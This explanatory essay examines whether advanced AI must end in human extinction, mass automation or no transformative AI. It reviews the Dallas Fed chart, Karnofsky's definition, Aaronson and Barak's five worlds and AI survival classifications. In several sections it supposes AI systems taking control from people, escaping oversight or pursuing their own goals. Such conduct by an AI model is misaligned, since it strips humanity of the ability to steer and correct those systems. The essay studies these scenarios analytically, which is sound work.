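# Intermediate outcomes of advanced AI between human extinction, mass automation and no transformative AI

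## The three outcomes and the terms used to describe them

Predictions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often describe one of three outcomes: AI kills everyone, machines take over nearly all the work that people now do for pay, or AI never becomes powerful enough to change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. The three-outcome claim is that advanced AI must end in one of these ways. An intermediate scenario is any outcome that fits none of them at the time someone judges it. Examples would be an economy in which machines do half the work and people earn a living from the other half, or a world in which people are still alive but have lost the power to steer their own future.

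### The Dallas Fed chart

*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, shows the three outcomes in a chart from June 2025. The chart plots United States gross domestic product (GDP) per person from 1870 to 2024 and extends it to 2050 along four lines. One continues the historical trend of about 1.9% growth a year. Another runs slightly above it and assumes that AI raises productivity modestly. The other two show a technological singularity, a point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and change becomes rapid and unpredictable. In the benign case, machines become able to produce everything, scarcity ends and the line leaves the top of the chart. In the other case, the machines turn malevolent, humanity dies out and GDP falls to zero.

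The modest line rises at about 2.1% a year for ten years, as Thornhill, in *Who’s right about AI*, reported. (Wynne and Derr write of an extra 0.3 percentage points, which would make 2.2%; rounding presumably explains the difference.)

These lines do not have equal support. Growth stayed close to the 1.9% trend through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer. For the modest lift, Wynne and Derr used the lowest estimate from economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, whose estimates ranged from 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points a year, with a median of 1.5. The two singularity lines are not based on any calculation, and Richey objects in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that they come from no model, regression or even spreadsheet. Wynne and Derr themselves call both lines hypothetical and see little evidence for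 putting much weight on either. They also do not claim that the four lines cover every possible outcome.

There is a wide gap between the modest line and the near-vertical one. Ten years of growth at 0.3 percentage points above trend would leave output per person about 3% higher than it would otherwise have been. The gain would be about 16% at Goldman's median and about a third at the top of the range. The chart shows only the smallest of these gains, which Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* puts at roughly $2,900 per person a year by 2050. The article also notes that the chart omits a lower outcome, described by Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, in which an AI bubble bursts or slowly deflates and leaves negligible gains in productivity.

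Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modelled an "extreme" path for the years to 2030. In it, GDP growth reaches 15% a year, and GDP ends 32% above the level it would have reached without AI, but people still do more than half of today's cognitive work. That economy is far above the chart's modest line, but it still has scarcity.

Measuring outcomes by GDP per person hides further differences. The figure would be the same in a country where people and machines share the work as in one where machines do all of it and people live on dividends, if both produced the same amount per person. It could also stay high in a country whose citizens no longer decided anything.

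### Extinction, mass automation, non-arrival and transformative AI

Extinction means that every human being dies. If some people survive, the outcome is a different one, however bad it is for them.

Mass automation means that machines do nearly all the work that people now do for pay, and that no comparable amount of new paid work replaces it. Without the second condition, the history of farming would qualify, since machines now do most of what people did for a living in 1800, although those people's descendants have other jobs. Work that machines could do but people still do does not count as automated.

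Non-arrival means that nobody ever builds transformative AI. In practice, a finding of non-arrival always applies to a limited period, because an observer in 2050 could report that no such system existed yet but could not rule one out for 2080. Both slow lines on the Dallas Fed chart fall into this category.

The definition of non-arrival depends on what transformative AI is. The usual source is Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, who needed a term to guide the grants of the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder. Roughly, Karnofsky wrote, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that wording leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, under which any one of the following is enough:

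- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition;
- AI that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its centre that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

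Karnofsky points out that neither definition strictly implies the other. The rough definition concerns what happens to the world, while the test of jobs and wages concerns what AI can do, so a system could pass the test without being used. The test's threshold is also only half, well short of the "nearly all" in mass automation. Transformative AI could therefore arrive by this test and still leave people with a large part of the work. The definitions alone don't rule this out, so anyone who holds the three-outcome claim has to argue against it.

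Readers often take "transformative AI" to mean something weaker than its definition. Open Philanthropy later wrote that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, perhaps in part because AI is so often called a "4th industrial revolution". Business consultants and government offices have long said that AI is "transforming" finance or health care, but they do not mean a change as large as the move from hunting and gathering to settled farming.

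Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to clear up the confusion by distinguishing degrees of change. All the degrees involve change that is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. They differ in how large the change is and how many parts of life it affects.

Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of the AI available when they wrote, in surveillance or drone swarms, might already be enough. Transformative AI, as they use the term, affects most important aspects of life and brings a pervasive rise in productivity. They compare it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Radically transformative AI changes the long-run measures of human well-being,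 as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. They could find no single technology as a precedent for this highest level. Clusters of inventions seem to have produced both revolutions, and AI may be more like a cluster than a single invention.

Only their highest degree matches Karnofsky's threshold, so "transformative AI" has a lower threshold in one text than in the other. The three-outcome claim uses the higher one. If AI changed daily life and work as much as electricity did and then levelled off, that would, strictly speaking, count as no transformative AI, which awkwardly puts it in the same category as a world where the technology fizzles out. The claim is plausible partly because this category is so broad.

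Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could perform any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Both terms describe abilities, while transformative AI, as LessWrong's *Transformative AI* explains, describes effects. Karnofsky chose the term partly because AI that greatly sped up a few fields of science might transform the world and still lack many ordinary human abilities.

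Economists have since adopted the higher-threshold meaning of the term. In July 2026, Axios reported on a public statement about "the economics of transformative AI" with nearly 2,000 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. The statement warned of a transformation that could be larger and far faster than the industrial revolution.

### Other divisions into three

Writers on AI divide the future into three remarkably often, and they rarely choose the same three parts.

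Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted experts' published statements into schools of thought. Followers of the dominance doctrine expect the first state or company with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over all others. Its lead in AI research would help it pull further ahead, and it could use that lead to build weapons its rivals could not defend against. Followers of the extinction doctrine expect much the same pace of progress but think that nobody will be able to control the result, so humanity will die out or be left permanently powerless. Followers of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over some or most human tasks while states, markets and the human species carry on.

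These doctrines divide the future differently from the three-outcome claim. Dominance has no counterpart in the claim. A single government with an obedient superintelligence might automate all work or forbid it, and its subjects would be alive in either case. The extinction doctrine combines two outcomes that the claim has to separate, the death of humanity and its disempowerment, which is the loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future whether or not people survive. The two could happen in different decades. Amadori and colleagues quote the researcher David Dalrymple, who thought an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty.

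The replacement doctrine is broader still. Some of its followers expect only partial automation, in which machines do a large share of paid work and people still do a share that matters to output and income. Others expect people to drop out of production almost entirely and participate in the economy only as owners of capital and consumers. Amadori and colleagues assign to this doctrine both Yann LeCun, who expected human-level AI to take years if not decades, and the essays in which Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, foresee the automation of most jobs. Mass automation is thus one end of a range, and the rest of the range consists of intermediate cases that people already predict. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the doctrines are porous and that many experts hedge across them. Their classification describes opinions and should not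 be expected to be exhaustive.

*What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026), a February 2026 speech by a governor of the United States Federal Reserve, describes three scenarios for work and growth and does not consider extinction. Under gradual adoption, AI spreads like earlier general-purpose technologies, perhaps a bit faster. Some occupations disappear and others emerge, many workers retrain, and real wages rise. In a "jobless boom", AI agents and robots displace workers so quickly that a large share of the population becomes essentially unemployable. Paid work survives in a few manual or highly skilled trades and in roles where customers prefer a human being. In the third scenario, growth in AI stalls because training data, electricity or capital runs short. The boost to productivity is small and fades, and the danger shifts from workers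 to lenders and investors, though AI might still become as common in offices as email.

By Karnofsky's threshold, gradual adoption and the stall probably both count as non-arrival, although people would experience a long productivity boom very differently from a financial bust. Barr also allowed that different sectors might follow different scenarios at different speeds. An economy with a jobless boom in software and gradual adoption in nursing would not fit any single scenario in Barr's scheme, or any single outcome in the three-outcome claim.

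Barr judged that the research so far fitted gradual adoption best, without ruling out anything more extreme. This is weak evidence about the eventual outcome, because Korinek and colleagues, who divide the near future into modest, substantial and extreme change, find that almost all of the divergence between their scenarios comes after 2027. Small effects on employment to date could mean that the effects will stay small, or that a much larger change has only begun. Their scheme is selective too. It leaves out catastrophic risks and advances in robotics, and its most extreme scenario is a case of partial automation.

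The common use of three categories is therefore not evidence that the possible outcomes divide into three kinds. Wynne and Derr sort outcomes by growth, Amadori and colleagues mostly by who ends up with power, and Barr by the speed of adoption. A case that fits one category in one scheme can overlap two in another.

### What AI can do, what people use it for, and who decides

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing three questions: what an AI system can do (capability), what people and firms have it do (use), and who decides what it may do and whether they can enforce that decision (control). Karnofsky's test of jobs and wages is about capability, mass automation is about use, and disempowerment is about control. Followers of the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about capability but disagree about control. The three-outcome claim needs further premises to get from an answer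 about capability to answers about use and control.

People currently use AI for less than it can do. Barr cites a Census Bureau survey in which 17% of American businesses reported using AI in December 2025. In March 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared an earlier rating of what language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) could do with records of what people use Claude for at work. In computing and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were rated as ones a language model could make at least twice as fast, while observed use covered 33%. Both numbers are rough. The rating reflects what models could do in early 2023, so it misses later improvements, and the records come from one company's products.

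One task on that list, authorising drug refills, shows how all three answers can differ. The rating puts it fully within reach of a language model, yet Anthropic had never observed Claude doing it. Anthropic gives legal constraints as one reason for such gaps in general, and they clearly apply here. According to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a briefing by the law firm Quarles, most American states' medical and pharmacy laws are based on the assumption that a licensed human issues a prescription.

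On 6 January 2026 the state of Utah allowed software to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions without a clinician taking part at the time, under an agreement between its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic, a health technology start-up. The permission covers renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents the programme as the first of its kind in the country. Doctronic says that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026), but this figure measures agreement with doctors, not the health of patients. The software's abilities were the same on 5 and 7 January, and it came into use because the state had permitted it.

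It is less clear who had the right to give that permission. Neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah officials waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It urged the state to suspend the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* recounts. Eleven of the board's fourteen members had signed the letter, according to Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), which came a day later. The doctors on the board had lost a decision to other human officials,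 not to an AI.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October the state went further and let an AI from another company, Nolla Health, write initial prescriptions for acne. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and after that checks a weekly sample. The AI's use grows and the physician's role in each decision shrinks over these stages, though the software itself may not improve at all.

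## The argument that no other outcome is possible

People tend to assume the three-outcome claim without arguing for it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *(M)ending the World* quotes the blogger Freddie deBoer's comments about a podcast that asked whether AI was the end of the world or the dawn of a new one. deBoer called this framing utterly common and complained that people no longer discussed the safest bet, a world that mostly goes on as it has. The three-outcome claim includes that world as the case where transformative AI doesn't arrive, but it still excludes any outcome outside its three.

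Ruling out every other outcome takes roughly six premises. The list below reconstructs them from arguments that different writers make for different parts of the claim, and it does not quote anyone's position.

1. AI either becomes able to do nearly all valuable work or matters no more than ordinary technologies.
2. People and firms use AI for whatever it does better and more cheaply.
3. Such use removes nearly all paid human work.
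4. No government limit holds this back for long.
5. If humans lose control of AI, they die out.
6. Any state in between soon turns into one of the three outcomes.

Under the first premise, AI either stays comparable to ordinary technologies (non-arrival) or becomes able to do nearly all valuable work. If it can do that work, people either lose control of it and die out, or keep control and use it wherever it is better and cheaper. In that case, no law stops them for long, nearly all paid work disappears, and the result is mass automation. These steps don't use premise 6, which covers the cases in which another premise is false.

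The argument works only if "able" in premise 1 means able at a competitive cost. A machine that could do a cleaner's job at ten times the cleaner's wage would satisfy the premise as worded but displace nobody. The argument also assumes that people control either all powerful AI systems or none of them, which leaves out a world in which they control some and have lost control of others.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) come close to defending premises 2, 3, 4 and 6 together. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They argue that there is no real choice between AI tools that assist workers and AI agents that replace them, because agents are so much more useful that somebody will build them.

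Barnett and colleagues argue partly from history. Inventions tend to appear soon after the earlier inventions they depend on, often in several places at once. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Governments can hold back nuclear power because coal and gas are good substitutes, but they have not stopped countries from building nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. On jobs, Barnett and colleagues compare a vacuum cleaner, which still needs a person in the room, with a thousand robots that could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They therefore expect AI to assist workers only in the short run.

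The history does not fully support the premises. Simultaneous discovery is evidence about when inventions appear, but only weak evidence about how widely people use them or what work people do afterwards. The robots would put cleaners out of a job, but the example does not show whether they would find another. Barnett and colleagues also concede that people may be able to delay such a technology or regulate its use, and insist only that humanity cannot forgo it altogether. A society that had AI able to do all work but restricted its use for a century would be an intermediate scenario. Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, rejects the determinism and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies before others.

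### What happens when a premise is false

If premise 1 is false, AI may stop advancing after it becomes transformative but before it causes mass automation. It might run most laboratories, write nearly all software and double the rate of economic growth while people still build houses, teach children and sit as judges.

If people do not use AI for everything it does better and more cheaply than humans do, a wide gap could persist between what it can do and what people use it for. Patients might insist on a human nurse, and firms might prefer tools that help their staff over agents that replace them. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) reject the idea that AI has an internal logic that favours automation, and think that developers can still choose to build more tools that help workers.

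People might also use AI wherever it is cheaper than human labour and still have jobs, contrary to premise 3. Displaced workers could move to new kinds of work, as the descendants of farm labourers did. Or the few tasks left to people could become so valuable that most people earned a living from them.

Premise 4 rules out lasting government limits on AI. One such limit, a ban, might stop anyone from ever building transformative AI. That would be non-arrival by definition, so the three-outcome claim would still hold, even though the cause was political rather than technical. Governments might instead allow transformative AI but restrict what it does, for example by reserving medical decisions, policing or the courts for people. This would be persistent governance, in which human institutions go on deciding, and enforcing, what AI may be built and used for. Because AI would already have transformed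 the world, this result fits none of the three outcomes.

If premise 5 is false, AI systems could take control and leave people alive. Those people might live well or badly, with or without work, but they would no longer decide what happens to them.

Without premise 6, the other five premises still lead to one of the three outcomes, but they do not guarantee how soon. Partial automation might last eighty years before mass automation, and someone could spend a whole career in that period without ever seeing the final outcome.

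### Rescuing the conclusion with premise 6

A defender of the three-outcome claim can use premise 6 to restore the conclusion after any of the other premises has failed. If governments agree on a ban and enforce it for twenty years, the defender can reply that the ban will break down. If AI stalls after taking over half of all work, the defender can predict that research will resume. If AI takes over and spares people, the defender can predict that it will eventually want their land and energy.

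In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make several arguments of this kind, although their subject is survival and not the three-outcome claim. A ban on AI development would last only if the parties had no sufficient reason to abandon it. The philosophers see strong reasons to abandon it, because each company or country could gain a great deal by developing AI, while the risk would fall on everyone. They also consider powerful AI systems that have no interest in people and leave the Earth. AI laboratories would then try again to build systems they could exploit. Even perfectly safe AI might not last, since its developers would be tempted to give up a little control for much more power.

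Cappelen and colleagues add that small risks accumulate. If a state of affairs has a probability *p* of ending each year, and the years are independent, its probability of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an annual risk of 1%, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

This calculation depends on the risk staying constant. If the risk started at 1% a year and halved every fifty years, the state would have a little under an even chance of lasting indefinitely. Cappelen and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection, in which AI helps make AI safer, but they expect the balance between danger and safety to fluctuate, so that new dangerous periods keep occurring. That may well be right, but it is a prediction about future technology that the arithmetic alone does not support.

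Premise 6 requires that every intermediate state end soon and in one of the three outcomes, so showing only that every such state ends would not be enough to establish it. For example, a ban could give way to partial automation, and a serious accident could then bring back the ban. The arguments about equilibrium do not rule out such a cycle.

Over a long enough period, the argument from accumulating risk also counts against two of the three outcomes. Extinction is permanent, but mass automation might not be, because machines that did all the work could later kill everyone, or people could decide to take some of the work back. The absence of transformative AI would last only if something permanently prevented its development. Without such a barrier, constant risk over thousands of years would leave extinction as the only outcome.

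Premise 6 is also very close to the conclusion it supports. Anyone who accepts it does not need the other five premises, because it already implies that every state either is one of the three outcomes or will soon become one. It therefore needs at least as much independent support as the three-outcome claim.

### True by definition, or true of the world

The claim is easier to defend if "non-arrival" means everything other than extinction and mass automation. The three outcomes then cover every possible future by definition, and no discovery about AI could show otherwise, just as "it will either rain tomorrow or not" is true whatever the weather.

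Categories defined to cover every possible case can be useful. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, sorts harms to society with what it describes as an exhaustive decision tree. One of its six types covers harms for which no single institution is primarily responsible. The other five depend on what the technology's creators intended and whether the technology serves those intentions. Every harm should fit somewhere in such a tree, but a reader can't infer from this how likely or serious any of them is.

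*Which AI future will we get?*, a question on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, lists five possible futures. If none of them applies, the person running the market settles it in favour of the closest one. This rule makes the list exhaustive, and bettors need some such rule to get paid, but the payout doesn't show that the winning description was accurate.

A similar mistake is easy to make with non-arrival. Someone might defend the three-outcome claim using the broad meaning, then draw conclusions from the narrow one, which is that nobody ever builds transformative AI. The claim is a prediction, and needs the six premises, only under the narrow meaning. Under that meaning, a family that expects neither extinction nor mass automation could reasonably plan for schools, careers and governments much like today's. Under the broad meaning, the same family could still face an economy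 that has lost half its jobs, or permanent rule by machines that let people go on working.

### The date chosen, and outcomes that occur together

Suppose that developers build transformative AI in 2045, people and machines share the work until 2080, machines do nearly all of it from then on, and humanity dies out in 2140. In 2040, transformative AI would not yet have arrived. The outcome would be intermediate in 2060, mass automation in 2100 and extinction in 2150. The claim that only three outcomes are possible would therefore be false in 2060 and true at the other three dates.

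Forecasters have to set a date for this reason. The question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolves on 1 January 2050. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* uses the same five worlds but does not resolve until 2150, because 2050 might be too early for a correct answer. Cappelen and colleagues choose a period of a few thousand years, though they think their arguments also apply to shorter ones.

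Premise 6 is easier to defend if the date is later, but the conclusion then matters less to anyone alive now. An intermediate scenario that lasted sixty years would be brief on a scale of millennia but longer than most people's working lives. "Soon" therefore has no fixed meaning in the premise, and a defender who first means decades and switches to centuries under criticism has changed the claim.

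The three outcomes can also overlap. Amadori and colleagues describe one route to catastrophe in which people gradually cede control as AI systems replace them in all economic, political and social functions. Mass automation would come first and help cause extinction. If the machines kept working after the last person died, both descriptions would be true at once.

Humanity could also go extinct without transformative AI ever arriving. Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, imagines a laboratory that uses AI to speed up its research on a pathogen and accidentally starts a pandemic. Borretti thinks something like this could probably happen with today's AI. If the pandemic killed everyone, nobody would ever build transformative AI, unless the extinction itself counts as the transformation.

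Premise 5 doesn't cover such cases, because nobody has lost control of an AI system in them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) includes a related possibility, in which AI leads humanity to extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point. These cases don't contradict the claim that the three outcomes are exhaustive, because extinction is already one of them, but they do mean that the outcomes' probabilities need not add up to 100%.

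Mass automation and the absence of transformative AI do exclude each other, because AI that did nearly all paid work would easily meet Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages test for transformative AI.

### Five worlds and the space between them

The five worlds in these betting and forecasting questions come from *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak. They first ask whether AI progress will stall fairly soon. If it does, the result is AI-Fizzle. If not, they ask whether civilisation will recognisably continue, and then whether the result is good or bad for people.

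In AI-Fizzle, AI replaces some fraction of jobs and improves productivity but disappoints as nuclear power did, perhaps because costs rise so steeply with reliability that people remain the better choice for most jobs. In Futurama, AI brings a revolution comparable to the industrial one, doing many experts' tasks at a small fraction of the cost while remaining a tool. In AI-Dystopia, much the same technology brings mass surveillance and heavy job losses while a tiny elite grows rich. In Singularia, AI systems no longer need people but treat them as benevolent gods might. In Paperclipalypse, they kill everyone, out of hostility or indifference.

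Premise 1 is false in Aaronson and Barak's Futurama scenario, where AI matters as much as the industrial revolution and people still direct it. It is also false in their AI-Dystopia scenario, unless the job losses are nearly total, in which case the scenario is mass automation. Premise 5 is false in their Singularia scenario, where people have lost control but are thriving.

Aaronson and Barak do not claim that their list is exhaustive. The physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where to put a world in which everyone becomes a cyborg, and Aaronson replied that it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on what one thinks of life as a cyborg. They also acknowledge in the post that some people could call a future Futurama while others called the same future AI-Dystopia, so the categories depend partly on value judgements.

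Aaronson and Barak modeled their scenarios on a 1995 essay by Russell Impagliazzo, which described five worlds that might follow from unsolved problems in the theory of computation. Those worlds correspond to precise, mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, so people have always lived in exactly one of them without knowing which. Aaronson and Barak point out that the effects of AI, by contrast, also depend on discoveries, laws and social choices, and that humanity could end up in a mixture of worlds or move from one to another.

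Daniel Paleka, another commenter, objected that Aaronson and Barak had grouped possible worlds by outcome and then described one typical world from each group. The groups look well separated because the typical worlds are so different, but two nearly identical worlds might end very differently because one person made one different decision.

Aaronson also said in the same discussion that the worlds are points on a continuum. A sufficiently extreme Futurama is effectively Singularia, and a sufficiently extreme AI-Dystopia is effectively Paperclipalypse. If he is right, a classification needs thresholds, such as the share of paid work that machines must do before it counts as "nearly all". If Paleka is right, even precise thresholds would not help much with prediction, because small causes could push the world across them.

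The three-outcome claim is open to the same objection. A world where everyone is dead, a world where nobody needs to work and a world much like the present one are about as far apart as possible. Anyone who considers only these three will see a gap between them, but the gap results from which outcomes were chosen. *Three AI Futures*, a 2025 opinion article in Communications of the ACM, describes a different three: a merger of humans with superintelligent machines, a utopia of pervasive automation and a world full of autonomous AI agents.

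Another commenter, John Lawrence Aspden, reached something very close to the three-outcome claim from the five worlds. Aspden could not believe in Futurama or AI-Dystopia, arguing that intelligent agents would not be content to serve as tools and that people would certainly turn intelligent tools into agents. Removing those two worlds leaves AI-Fizzle, Singularia and Paperclipalypse, which roughly correspond to non-arrival, mass automation and extinction. Aspden then found a fizzle hard to imagine too, which left only Singularia and Paperclipalypse. The argument depends entirely on the reason for rejecting the middle worlds, which amounts to a version of premise 6.

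Some researchers identify the main uncertainties before choosing scenarios. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used morphological analysis, which lists the main uncertain factors and the values each could take, then looks for consistent combinations. They presented five scenarios, including plateaus in AI capabilities. The same method could be applied to the six premises. Each can be true or false, which gives 64 combinations. Many of these would be similar, but there is no obvious reason why they should reduce to three.

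### A tree with a branch for ordinary work

Borretti's map of the future, published in November 2026, has ten end points. Two branch off directly from the present: extinction through misuse, as in the laboratory accident, and an international agreement to stop developing superintelligence. The other eight depend first on whether AI becomes massively better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks.

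If it does not, Borretti asks whether lesser AI still automates almost all jobs. If so, the result is a "Permanent Underclass", in which all income comes from capital or welfare and people's place in society depends on how much they owned when automation happened. If not, the result is "Enduring Complementarity", in which AI stays very good at some things and worse than people at others. Some people lose their jobs, but there is no mass unemployment, and most move into managing and dealing with other people. Labour loses some bargaining power to capital.

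The three-outcome claim leaves out the Enduring Complementarity branch, which requires rejecting premise 1. This branch is not always an intermediate scenario, because answering "no" to full automation covers both an economy in which AI does 5% of today's work and one in which it does 80%. The first would presumably be non-arrival, and only something nearer the second would be partial automation on the scale of an industrial revolution. Borretti calls this branch the mundane future and puts no figure on it. As with the five worlds, the yes-or-no question covers every case, but the description attached to the answer fits only some of the cases under it.

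The branches for superintelligence depend on whether developers can give it the values they want. If they fail, the result may be fatal, which Borretti calls "Classic Doom", or survivable. In the survivable outcome, called "Orion's Arm" after a science-fiction setting, the superintelligence mostly leaves people alone and goes to another star to pursue its own goals. This outcome requires premise 5 to be false. If developers succeed, the future depends on whose wishes the AI follows and how many such systems there are. In one case, a single AI rules everyone according to an impersonal system of values. Borretti warns that these values could drift over millions or billions of years, so even this apparently final state might change.

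If the international agreement holds, premise 4 is false. If it fails, Borretti writes, humanity goes back to the start, so this end point may only be a delay.

Borretti asks about jobs only where there is no superintelligence. But if a superintelligence left people alone on Earth, they might still farm, trade and pay one another wages. Orion's Arm could therefore include a great deal of paid human work, depending on premises 2 and 3, which the tree does not separate.

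### Classifying the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* starts instead from a two-premise argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues identify four main ways one of these premises could be false. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Under alignment, powerful AI systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity. Under oversight, some systems have goals that would lead them to do so, but people can detect and disable them.

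The cultural plateau is inconsistent with premise 4. It need not mean non-arrival, because one version would keep fairly powerful AI and ban research into anything stronger. The technical plateau rules out only AI that could destroy humanity. Systems with very large economic effects could still exist, and in that case premise 1 is false as well.

Cappelen and colleagues' treatment of premise 5 depends on what they mean by survival. They say humanity has not survived if it is nearly extinct or if people have lost their autonomy and can no longer make meaningful choices. On their definition, humanity has survived if AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. They mention several such futures, including one in which AI runs the world's government and people flourish under it. They also imagine AI keeping people in something like a wildlife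 refuge, but acknowledge that on some definitions this would not fully count as survival. Both futures contradict premise 5 because people lose control without dying out.

Häggström's *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* divides the ways of avoiding catastrophe into three. A technical obstacle might stop AI before it can overpower humanity, alignment might turn out to be much easier than expected, or people might stop the race and enforce a moratorium. These resemble the first three of the four survival stories. The fourth, oversight, has no counterpart, so the division has no clear place for a future in which people keep dangerous AI systems in check.

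Häggström, a mathematician, says that this is not a clean partition. A serious technical obstacle might delay superintelligence until 2070 and give researchers time to solve a moderately hard alignment problem. Developers might also give up because they face both an obstacle and burdensome regulation, even though they could have overcome either one alone. Häggström suggests a possible fourth category, in which a pandemic unrelated to AI destroys civilisation first. The moratorium contradicts premise 4. The obstacle contradicts premise 1 only if AI stops well above the level of ordinary technologies. Easy alignment is consistent with all six premises, since obedient AI could still take over nearly all paid work.

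Neither classification covers work. Both divide the futures in which humanity survives by the reason it survives, and people might or might not have jobs in almost any of them. The classifications are therefore of little help in judging whether premises 2 and 3 are true.

Cappelen and colleagues do deal usefully with overlaps. Scientific barriers and a ban could both exist, so they put the stories in order and ask how likely each is to succeed if all the earlier ones have failed. They compare this to a castaway waiting for a boat from either of two companies. Both might send one, but the chance of rescue can be calculated from how likely the first is to send a boat and how likely the second is to send one if the first does not.

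The chance of destruction is then the product of the four chances of failure. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, gets 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 10% for each story, the chance of destruction is about 66%, and at 90% it is 1 in 10,000. These inputs are illustrations, not estimates. In the 50% case, the cultural plateau has 25% of the total probability. A three-way division would have to count all of that as non-arrival, including any worlds in which governments had allowed transformative AI but nothing beyond it.

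The same method can make the three outcomes exclusive. If everyone is dead at a chosen date, the outcome is extinction. If people survive and the world has reached mass automation, the outcome is mass automation. Any other world counts as non-arrival so far if nobody has built transformative AI, and as an intermediate scenario if somebody has. Every possible world then falls into exactly one of four categories, and only something like the six premises could show that the intermediate category is empty.

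This order still doesn't distinguish outcomes by who is in control. If machines did nearly all paid work, the world would count as mass automation whether the machines also governed or citizens owned them and voted on what to do with them.

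## Large effects without general replacement of workers

If AI is all or nothing (premise 1) and its use follows its ability (premise 2), then its ability determines the outcome. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both premises in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge of them. The word doesn't imply an upper limit on AI's eventual effect.

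### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of that use through society, as organisations, laws and habits adapt. Benefits and harms come mostly from use, so a sudden jump in what models can do need not cause one in output or unemployment.

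Experience from the later stages also feeds back into the earlier ones. Developers of self-driving cars needed road data to improve their software, and needed better software before they could safely collect data on harder roads. That loop took over two decades. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours, because losing a simulated game does no harm. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this account with AI 2027, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation inside a laboratory. A laboratory cannot produce useful AI alone if that AI depends on experience gained in hospitals, law firms and warehouses.

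The main historical example is electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification barely affected productivity statistics. The large gains came only when factory owners rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. These changes took a great deal of experimenting in one industry after another.

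Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an earlier survey of about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about individuals, such as assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a tool from the medical software company Epic meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

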